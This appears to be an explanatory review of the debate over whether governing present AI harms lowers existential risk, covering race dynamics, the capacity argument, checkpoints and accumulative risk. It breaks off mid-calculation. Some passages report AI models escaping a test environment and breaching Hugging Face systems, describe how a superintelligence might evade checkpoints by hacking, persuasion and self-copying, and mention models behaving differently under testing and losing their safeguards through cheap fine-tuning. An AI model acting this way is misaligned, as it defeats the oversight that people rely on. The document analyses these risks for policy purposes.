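# Does solving present AI harms help prevent an AI catastrophe?

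## What the question asks and how it arose

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people. Fraudsters use it to imitate voices, and officials rely on it for decisions that turn out to be wrong. Many researchers think that far more capable systems could kill everyone or permanently cripple humanity. People who work on these problems disagree about whether controlling the present harms would make such a catastrophe less likely. The disagreement matters in practice because a legislature with time for only one AI bill, or a foundation with money for only one programme, has to assume some answer when it chooses what to address.

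### Present harms, existential risk and three races

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful decisions, sexual deepfakes, fraud, and chatbots that worsen a user's mental crisis. In a well-known case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) classifies risks by scope and severity, and calls a risk existential if it would inflict a crushing loss on all or almost all future generations. It includes four classes of existential risk: humanity could go extinct, survive without ever reaching technological maturity, reach it in a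 dismal form that cannot be repaired, or reach it in a good form and later ruin its prospects. The usual AI example is a system that becomes more capable than its makers, pursues something they did not intend, and cannot be switched off. A world regime that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would also count, even if it killed nobody. "Extinction-level risk" is a narrower term for the danger that everyone dies.

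Bostrom uses Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills 100% to explain why existential catastrophe deserves its own category. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much greater than the step from peace to 99%, though most people think the reverse, because only killing everyone removes all that could have come afterwards. The possibility of recovery makes a practical difference even if one doesn't accept the calculations Bostrom builds on this (at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, on his conservative count). Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* calls a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways of coping, and "terminal" if they cannot. A lifetime prison sentence is terminal for the prisoner, but the surrounding society carries on and can change the law that led to it, which nobody is in a position to do after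 an existential catastrophe.

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to take less care or less time because others will gain if it doesn't. For example, a company plans three months of testing but launches after one month because it learns that a rival will do so. At least three races are going on, though people often speak of "the race" as if there were only one.

Companies compete for users and revenue. Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that market forces favour usefulness over harmlessness, because profit depends more directly on what a system can do than on restraint. A companion chatbot that keeps a distressed teenager talking fits this pattern, and a company can sell one without ever having trained a powerful model.

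Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also race to have the most capable one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced this race to a few lines of mathematics. Each of *n* teams draws an ability at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete ones). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A further number, the enmity *e*, measures how much a team minds losing: at 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad in its eyes as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, its own included, the teams settle at

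*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety where that figure would be 1 or more. At that level no team gains by changing its own precautions. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams settle at half safety and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle at one fifth, and the chance is 80%. Halve the enmity, and the two teams take every precaution. Let the two hostile teams learn each other's abilities, and the chance of disaster goes up to two thirds.

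The model assumes that skimping on safety makes a team faster, so it is not evidence that this is true. It also has a single finishing line, whereas real developers release one AI system after another. But it does explain how teams that would all prefer to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

States also compete over AI, for military and economic advantage. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, warned that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, and added that an arms race in AI-powered military technology had already begun. A government in such a race is poorly placed to regulate its own companies, because it may think a rule that slows them down helps a foreign power.

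A measure that affects one AI race may not affect another. A rule on companion chatbots changes how companies compete for users but may not affect the race to build the most capable model. A treaty between two governments on military AI could do nothing for teenagers who use those chatbots.

### The two camps

By 2016 the people worried about AI had split into "near-term" and "long-term" camps. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the long-term camp as wanting action now against superintelligent machines, even if these were decades or centuries away, because of the scale of what they could do. The near-term camp found this speculative and preferred to work on race and gender bias, violence by military robots and injuries from self-driving cars. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, had just called the fear of superintelligence a distraction from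 AI's real problems. Baum thought that nobody had to choose. In an argument that anticipated much of the later debate, he pointed out that governments had weak links with the scientists who build AI, and therefore little capacity to make sensible policy about it. Better links, he argued, would help against both kinds of threat.

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considered what the two camps might be competing for. She was willing to give up media attention, because she thought most coverage of superintelligence did harm anyway. She saw little competition for money, because the donors behind long-term work were unlikely to have funded anything else, and little for talent, because the two kinds of problem attracted different people. This was a fair description of two small fields in 2018, but it leaves out competition for legislators'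 time.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide between the two sets of concerns a mistake. They argued that research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so people who care most about the distant future have reason to pay attention to the present. People who work on present problems could in turn use the forecasting and contingency work of those focused on the long term. This shows that the two kinds of work are connected, but not how strongly, or whether the connections always help.

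A year later Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the labels apart. They found four separate distinctions inside them:

- capabilities: whether the worry is about current systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether the effects come at once or far in the future;
- certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative;
- extremity: whether to look at effects of every size or to put the largest first.

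All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another. For example, current algorithms might produce injustices with irreversible consequences for inequality, which would be a long-term problem caused by near-term technology. The labels also led people to rebut claims their opponents hadn't made. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the danger now. Other differences are moral, such as whether people alive today, or the worst off among them, have a special claim to help.

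The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have also become misleading about timing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) remark in *Views on AI aren't binary* that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while loss of control over AI may do serious damage within a decade. The terms "present harms" and "existential risk" at least don't imply that the first problem will end soon or that the second is far off.

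### From rivalry to connection

The dispute became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatures, and sharp criticism from researchers who thought it overlooked the harms the industry was already causing. In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise science fiction presented as science and to attend to today's problems. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety released a statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it.

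The company signatures made the critics more suspicious. Nature's editorial complained that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation, and that doomsday talk weakened the arguments for regulating their industry. In July, Price and Connelly (2023) objected in *Nature and the Machines* to critics who wanted to set the existential question aside or leave it to the distant future. By then each camp caricatured the other. Bristow and colleagues record the safety side's fear that working on algorithmic harms alone would be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, and the ethics side's charge that elites fear extinction because it is the only AI harm that would affect them.

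Meanwhile, some writers had begun to connect the two concerns. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in TIME that August, said in its subheading that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. This claim is separate from the question of which danger matters more. Someone can be certain that extinction would be worse than any number of deepfakes and still think that a law on deepfakes is the place to start, while someone who cares mainly about deepfakes can doubt that such a law does anything for human survival. The Future of Life Institute has itself taken up present harms. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps.

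Researchers have been slow to follow. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same camp. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to grade about 3,500 papers on how far each engaged with the other field. The model put 95.4% of them under "disengagement", 32 under "radical confrontation" and only 59 under "critical bridging", the paper's term for work that addresses the disagreements and looks for joint problems. The high disengagement figure probably reflects silence more than ill will, since a paper on bias in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss extinction.

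### Four ways in which it could help

A law could, for example, require companies to stop their chatbots from worsening a user's mental crisis, with third-party audits (by a body independent of the developer) to check compliance. Such a law could improve humanity's prospects in four ways, and each would need different evidence to support it.

A chatbot law could lower the existential risk itself if the harm it prevents is part of a longer path to catastrophe. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes one such path, in which algorithmic bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies together lock in far more extreme inequality than exists today. One chatbot law would remove a small part of that path at most, so its effect on existential risk depends heavily on how such harms add up.

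Solving present AI harms could build capacity for preventing a catastrophe. After a few years, there would be auditors who know how to examine a model, officials who have read AI companies' internal documents, and court rulings on who is liable for what a chatbot does. It is unclear whether any of this would help against a system that deceives its auditors.

Solving present AI harms could strengthen or weaken the political will to prevent a catastrophe. Voters who see one rule work may ask for a stronger one, or they may conclude that AI has been dealt with and turn to other things. The second outcome is called crowding out, where a small measure lowers support for a larger one.

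A chatbot law could also reduce a cause that present harms and catastrophic risks share. If the law binds every competitor, no company loses users by taking care, so companies have less reason to skimp on safety. Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressures among the root causes that both camps want to address. But the law would ease only the pressure to compete for users, unless its audits also covered what frontier developers do before release.

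The effects need not point the same way. A law might train excellent auditors and send the legislature home satisfied.

Even if addressing present harms clearly helps, it may not be the best use of effort. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016) argues that showing something helps falls well short of showing it is best. Lewis imagines a man who believes that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts and, when a friend says she cares about human welfare, claims that it is best for human welfare too. Two aims can be loosely related without the same action being best for both, just as good runners may tend to be good throwers without the same athlete being champion at both. It would therefore be unsurprising if governing present harms reduced existential risk somewhat, but a little surprising if it were the most useful thing anyone could do, especially when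 the people who say so were already committed to it. Lewis allows that the coincidence is less surprising when there are few options, which may matter in politics, where perhaps two or three AI bills have any chance of passing in a given year.

Four positions have come out of this dispute:

- The capacity argument holds that governing present harms builds laws, skills, alliances and trust that people can later use against existential risk.
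- On the view known as accumulative existential risk, unsolved present harms are themselves a route to catastrophe, because many smaller injuries can weaken a society until it can no longer recover.
- The root-cause argument traces both present harms and existential risk mainly to race dynamics, and concludes that these must be addressed directly.
- Those who doubt that the lessons carry over think extinction-level dangers so unlike ordinary harms, above all in allowing no second attempt, that experience with one is a poor guide to the other.

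## The case that governing present harms prepares society for extinction-level risk

People who make the capacity argument usually do so in a sentence or two, on the way to proposing a particular law. Written out in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. To prevent an extinction-level catastrophe, societies will need institutions that can find out what AI developers are doing, judge how dangerous it is, and stop it if necessary.
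2. Such institutions take years to build.
3. Governing present harms builds parts of them: laws, trained officials and auditors, methods of measurement, precedents, public trust and alliances.
4. Governments can adapt enough of these parts to extinction-level risk in time for them to matter.
5. Governing present harms does not use up more time and political will than it creates.
6. Therefore, governing present harms makes an extinction-level catastrophe less likely.

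This conclusion does not settle whether present harms should come first or whether governments must also do other things. Most of the disagreement is about whether governments can adapt the institutions they build, and how quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the history of aviation, nuclear energy and medicine as a substantial reason to be cautious about predictions of doom, because each field developed standards and regulators for its hazards. But it leaves open how well and how soon institutions will adapt to AI. If dangerous capabilities grow faster than the means of controlling them, a country can improve its institutions every year and still fall further behind.

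### Laws that can be amended

Three American law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), state the argument most plainly in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They point out that once the first AI rules exist, lawmakers can meet new threats by amending them instead of writing laws from scratch. A first statute has to settle many questions that an amendment can leave alone, such as what counts as an AI system, which agency is in charge, what companies must hand over and how they can appeal. A legislature that later becomes worried about extinction could add a new duty or a new class of system to the existing law.

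The AI researcher Andrew Critch had made a similar point in 2020 about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's law on how companies use personal data. He thought the law was far from perfect but valuable because it settled whether Europe would regulate technology companies' use of data, so later lawmakers could go straight to how. He thought society would also need some control over private uses of computing power, because a law about personal data would not cover a dangerous system built without human data. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, using computing power but no data from human games.

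Some laws on present harms lay more groundwork for governing extinction-level risk than others. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the long article behind their essay, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) defend systemic regulation, meaning rules on the technology itself, starting at the research stage. Most of their examples are of this type. Officials who screen models before release may catch discriminatory models as well as dangerous ones. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, can check for abusive language and also show how easily people can manipulate the model and what dangerous information it contains. A ban on sexual deepfakes, by contrast, punishes whoever makes or spreads the images and gives officials no reason to examine a developer's work. The professors also welcome narrow laws, but much of what they say about groundwork doesn't apply to these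 laws.

Even a broad law may have the wrong structure. Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system faces the strictest duties depends largely on its intended use, and whether a model does depends largely on the computing power used to train it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that neither test suits AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, because their risks depend on how they behave once they are in use. An amendment that replaced a law's whole way of sorting risks would be close to a new law.

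American states already have many AI laws that they could amend. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The media call all of these bills "AI legislation", though they cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI. Some lawyers would prefer fewer such laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law must not chase technology, partly because of regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control the body meant to regulate it. Capture matters for the capacity argument because an agency that companies captured while it was regulating chatbots would still be captured when a legislature put it in charge of more dangerous technology.

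### Officials, auditors and ways to measure

*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) looks for measures that would satisfy people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms, each for their own reasons. The first is expertise inside government. Regulators need staff who can keep up with the industry whatever harm they are trying to prevent, and the American agencies then in charge of AI policy were typically short of both money and such staff.

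Arnold and Toner also wanted a better science of measurement. They called the existing ways of measuring AI systems' abilities and risks rudimentary by the standards of any other scientific field. Red teamers improvised their tests, so nobody could repeat them or use them to compare two systems, and marketing departments could pick the most flattering results. Someone who learns to write repeatable tests can apply that skill to bias in hiring software or to knowledge of weapons, though each needs its own test.

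Their other proposals were independent auditors, a public system for tracking incidents, compulsory disclosure for high-stakes AI, and clear liability for damage. Of these, liability would work least well against extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, an anonymous participant observes that a company whose system wiped out humanity would never have to pay for it. Courts can make a company compensate an injured teenager's family, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. After an extinction there would be no courts or claimants, so liability gives the company no reason to weigh that harm against the profits from rushing.

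Rules also don't always create expertise. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), which reviews five years of research, warns of "symbolic compliance", where companies set up the committees and write the documents that a regulator expects without changing what they do. It recommends that governments require or reward the skills themselves, through dedicated staff, continuing training, internal reviews and clear routes for raising concerns. Symbolic compliance is a real problem for the premise that governing present harms builds capacity, because officials who spend years checking that forms are complete may learn little else.

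Some people who worry mainly about superintelligence also want to build capacity in stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends finding current areas of consensus and building up to stronger measures. But the skills it recommends that governments fund include using satellite images and public sources to verify what AI projects are doing. An agency that polices deepfakes would have little opportunity to learn how to do that.

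### Research that makes a rule feasible

Critch's larger argument was that technical research could contribute to "existential safety" mainly by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". By existential safety he meant, roughly, preventing existential risk from AI. A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society as a whole, such as the demand that automated decisions be fair.

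The process has three steps. Researchers foresee a demand that the public or governments will make in the next ten to thirty years. They publish early solutions, which makes the demand legitimate by showing that companies could meet it. Companies then use the solutions. The solutions need to come early because legislatures rarely require what looks impossible. Companies can say that nobody could comply if the necessary techniques are ten years away, and they may even believe it, but this claim is much harder to defend once the techniques exist. Critch added that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since that would make later claims of feasibility less believable.

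On this view, fairness research helps to prevent extinction even if no fairness technique ever restrains a dangerous system, because it shows that society can make demands of AI developers and have them met. Critch expected accountability research to go further, because people who dislike being judged by a product they can't examine may start to ask why they can't examine the company that made it. He compared the industry with pharmaceuticals, where a company must get authorisation to develop synthetic viruses, follow standard safety protocols and allow third-party audits. In 2020 a technology company could experiment in private with potentially dangerous AI under virtually no such rules.

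Critch scored ten existing research areas out of ten for how much a contribution to each would help existential safety, how much studying it would teach someone thinking about the problem, and how neglected it was:

| Research area | What it works on | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | making an AI system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 6 |
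| Accountability | holding people and institutions responsible for what their AI does | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | keeping automated decisions fair, on various definitions | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | how people and machines deal with each other | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimisation | stopping a system from doing damage while it pursues a goal | 4 | 4 | 5 |
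| Agent foundations | the theory of agents and how they decide | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | training several AI agents that interact | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | keeping systems reliable when conditions change | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | teaching machines what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch gives fairness a 6 and preference learning (teaching machines what people want) a 1, though many people would consider preference learning much closer to the problem of controlling a powerful AI. He argues that preference learning mostly helps companies make products that people want to use, so the products arrive sooner and society has less time to agree on treaties. He calls the scores entirely subjective, and they depend on his belief that the danger comes mainly from many AI systems and institutions interacting in ways that nobody understands.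 Anyone who expects the danger to come from a single uncontrolled system would probably score preference learning near the top.

Readers disputed the scores in the comments. One complained that the post was too friendly to demands for regulation in general. This reader argued that many such demands will be unjust or do little for human survival, because established companies capture regulators and people often want to regulate things they know little about. Critch replied that he valued fairness research for getting technical researchers to start thinking about fairness, and that people fight less when things are fairer, which makes the world safer. He agreed that researchers should help only with legitimate demands. Another reader ranked fairness, accountability and interpretability lower because other solutions, some low-tech, were already available. This reader preferred areas without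 such alternatives, such as corrigibility, the study of how to build systems that let people correct them.

Critch's defence of fairness research assumes that a habit of thought will spread from work on fairness to work on existential safety. He acknowledged that most fairness research had not been done with existential safety in mind, and hoped this would change. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields were disengaged from each other, which suggests that the habit has not spread far in published research.

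### Precedent, trust and alliances

Arbel and colleagues think that the difficult step in politics is getting an issue onto the agenda, and that a country that recognises one kind of AI risk will be more open to recognising another. They compare AI risk to climate change, where they expect people who accept the long-term danger to notice present harms such as extreme weather, and vice versa. The survey research they cite found that people who experienced or recognised the effects of climate change were more likely to say they had changed their opinion about it. This gives the argument some support, but passing a law is much harder than changing opinions. Climate change is also a more favourable case than AI, because a severe flood is an example of what climate scientists warn about, while the public can learn very little from a sexual deepfake about whether a future system might kill everyone.

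Trust is the least developed part of the argument. An agency that has made chatbots safer can point to that record when it asks for power over a risk voters cannot see. But if its first rules are clumsy or companies ignore them, it will lose trust.

The argument also relies on alliances between people who want AI regulated for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that these people can work together without first agreeing on the reasons. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on a practical measure without resolving their deeper disagreement. This approach suits urgent shared problems where the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

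Stix and Maas give rules against AI-generated disinformation as an example of a policy that people can support for different reasons. Some want such rules to protect voters now, while others think a society that cannot tell what is true will handle a later crisis badly. Stix and Maas see similar room for agreement on rules for military AI, norms about publishing research that others could misuse, and limits on technology that lets authorities shape what citizens see and believe. Those limits could appeal both to people worried about surveillance and manipulation today and to people worried that one generation could use AI to impose its values on all later ones.

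Some researchers think experts have less influence when they are divided, and offer three historical cases. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate on nanotechnology to a caricature, which may have weakened the field's influence on policy. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists and lawyers set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles kept a common position, won over American officials and built links with Soviet scientists, which helped make the 1972 treaty possible. Three selected cases can't show that unity usually works, but the missile case suggests that it works when experts agree on a concrete goal.

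Stix and Maas also recommend a concrete goal. Agreeing on a certification scheme with named tests commits people to something, unlike agreeing that developers should be "responsible". They call agreement on vague principles the worst of both worlds, because it hides the disagreement and produces no policy. They also admit that a quick agreement on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another, and that the agreement may be brittle because nobody has worked out how far it extends.

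Brittleness is a particular problem for the capacity argument because the alliance has to survive the step from present harms to extinction-level risk, where its members' reasons differ most. Two groups may campaign together for audits and then fall out when the auditors clear a model of bias but find that it can help someone design a weapon. A common opponent may hold them together. Arnold and Toner cite a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy", and argue that the feud between the two groups mainly helps the industry's lobbyists.

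### Whether present problems provide enough checkpoints

Some people make the stronger claim that work on present problems is enough for now and extinction need not be a priority. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema magazine, July 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI (one better than people at almost any cognitive task) could conceivably cause human extinction. They think this is extremely unlikely because the AI would have to pass a series of "checkpoints", and at each one people would notice the danger and could step in.

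Richards and colleagues base their argument on how one species drives another extinct, by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does none of these to us at present. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have as much reason to preserve us as we have to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. To manage without us, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people would have a chance to object at every major step towards these. To hunt us, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to hand over. It might instead manipulate people into helping. To counter this, Richards and colleagues recommend work on the scams and falsehoods AI produces today, much as companies already train staff to spot phishing emails.

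They want research on existential risk to continue, but not as a global priority. They argue that attention is finite and that putting extinction first could impair work on known harms, while putting known harms first would not impair work on extinction. For example, limiting the open-source release of AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable AI, but could also make AI less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent. Tokson and colleagues had counted discouraging open-source development as one way laws against present harms could help with later ones.

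Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the checkpoints argument formally and reject most of it. They argue that once a superintelligence exists, it could get past the remaining checkpoints by earning money on financial markets, persuading people to do its work, hacking its way to weapons, and copying itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find an earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, more promising. But to use that checkpoint, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then all refrain. Recognising the danger may be hard because new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and methods for looking inside a model can give plausible but false explanations. Getting everyone to refrain may also be hard, since no leading laboratory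 joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

Part of this reply follows from the definition of superintelligence, and Richards and colleagues could fairly say that intelligence alone does not build a chip factory or run a power station. However, a superintelligent system might influence people into doing that work, and training staff to spot phishing emails offers little protection against a persuader far better than any human. A system could also pass some of the checkpoints without anyone's permission. In July 2026, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These models were not superintelligent, yet they reached systems that were meant to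 be closed to them. On the other hand, OpenAI disclosed the incident, which fits the checkpoints argument that dangers will become visible in time for people to respond.

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggests treating that as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might end the species. Calling extinction "extremely unlikely", as the Noema essay does, doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near that small. Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. Price was criticizing an editorial in Nature, but he considers a version of this objection. He thinks it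 is reasonable when the probabilities are tiny but irrelevant to AI, because the experts who are worried put them much higher.

A checkpoint helps only if somebody is watching, can recognise the danger and has the authority to stop it. Work on biased hiring software doesn't automatically produce someone who can do this. The claim that checkpoints will protect us therefore depends on the institutions that the capacity argument says we should build.

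### An example: audits of companion chatbots

Suppose a legislature requires every company that offers a companion chatbot to hire an accredited outside auditor once a year. The auditor plays a distressed user in long test conversations, and checks whether the chatbot encourages self-harm or directs the person to help. The auditor also reads the company's complaint records and internal test results. The company must report serious incidents to an agency within fifteen days, and the agency can fine it or order changes. A few years later the legislature decides that the same agency should oversee frontier models. It could reuse three things:

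- **Powers to demand documents.** Arnold and Toner want companies to disclose their training data, internal test results and risk management practices, and a frontier developer has all of these. By then, companies and the agency would have argued in court about trade secrets, and both would know where the limits are.
- **Accredited auditors.** The rules on who may act as an auditor, who pays and what happens to a careless one would need little change. Arnold and Toner suggest an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees the firms auditing listed companies' accounts. Such a body could supervise both kinds of audit.
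- **Incident reports.** The agency would have forms, deadlines and staff who know how to follow up a report. It would need a wider definition of an incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face they harmed no chatbot user, so a law that counted only injuries to users would have missed it.

The tests would mostly be new. Auditors of frontier models have to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and whether it behaves differently when it is being tested. A psychologist who understands suicidal teenagers has no special insight into these questions. The auditors would also need to test more than the product that customers see, because a model that passes an audit as released can lose its safeguards through further training. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment with a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million.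 The model refused to help a user who wanted to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. After researchers spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, it answered.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. It lists independent verification as a capacity needed for both risks to critical systems and catastrophic and existential risks. Red teaming, control over deployment and cross-border warnings appear only under catastrophic and existential risks. Risks to critical systems are quite different from the harms of companion chatbots, and a list of what governments need doesn't show that they can convert one capacity into another.

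The power to act before any harm occurs would be the hardest to add. A chatbot regulator can wait for evidence that users have suffered and still protect later users. A regulator of frontier models may have to stop a release because of a test result, before anyone has been hurt, and then defend the order in court against a company that stands to lose a lot of money. Arbel and colleagues offer a principle that could justify such an order. When the probabilities are unknown and the possible losses are catastrophic, they would have regulators choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, without waiting years for the uncertainty to clear. A law that imposes penalties only after an injury contains no such principle.

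How much carries over to extinction-level risk would partly depend on how the legislature drafted the chatbot law. The law could count near misses as incidents, and it could let the agency demand documents from any AI developer and suspend a product on evidence of serious risk. Each provision would make the law more useful later, but would also give frontier developers, who might otherwise have ignored a bill about companion chatbots, a reason to oppose it.

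## The case that unsolved present harms are themselves a route to catastrophe

On the accumulative view, governing present harms can lower existential risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because some of these harms weaken the society that would have to get through a later crisis. An agency that audits companion chatbots could therefore lower that risk even if it never regulated a frontier model and its staff learned nothing they could use against one. By the capacity argument, the same agency's work would have done nothing for human survival.

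### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024) gives the fullest statement of this view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that it happens through an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it might otherwise have survived triggers an irreversible collapse.

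Kasirzadeh explains how harms build up using ideas from systems analysis, which researchers also use to study power grids and financial markets. The process begins with local disturbances, such as a faulty model or a wave of false videos. These spread through the connections between institutions, and some then reinforce themselves. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round leaves the system less able to correct the next problem. Eventually the system reaches a threshold where a small disturbance can change it abruptly.

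Her illustration is set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each person has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets, and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because the public no longer trusts what it is told, and each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

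This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely any step is. She suggests testing the hypothesis with computer simulations. The trigger in her story, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so we can't tell from the story how much the earlier harms contributed.

### Present AI as a risk factor

A more modest version of the view is that present harms could make a catastrophe more likely without a general collapse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it isn't an existential risk itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might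 not threaten humanity's survival directly but could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways existing AI could make a catastrophe more likely. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and these systems favour content that makes users angry. This polarises voters, and their representatives become less willing to compromise on laws against large dangers. It also spreads falsehoods about vaccines and the climate, and a government can't contain a deadly pandemic if much of the public disbelieves its advice. Convincing fakes also let guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

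Other mechanisms involve power. AI may help cyberattackers more than defenders, which raises tension between states. An AI arms race could make a nuclear first strike more likely, encourage work on biological weapons and lead developers to cut corners on safety. Large technology companies can pressure governments, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a proposed law. Surveillance systems could help a repressive regime stay in power indefinitely.

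In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of these links, tension between states affects five of their six sources of existential risk. Surveillance affects only one, the risk of a lasting repressive regime. They call any ranking based on the diagram speculative, since counting links ignores how strong each one is. The ranking is also hard to use in defense of laws on present harms, because a law on deepfakes or chatbots would barely affect tension between states, the factor with the most links.

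### A worked example of failed recovery

A simple calculation shows how preventing present harms could reduce existential risk without preventing a single shock. All the numbers here are invented.

Let *s* be the yearly chance of a grave shock, such as a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, and *r* the chance that society never recovers from it. The yearly existential risk from such shocks is *s* × *r*, and the risk over *n* years is

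1 − (1 − *sr*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose *s* is 2%, and *r* is 10% in a society weakened by present AI harms but 6% in one where those harms no longer weaken recovery.

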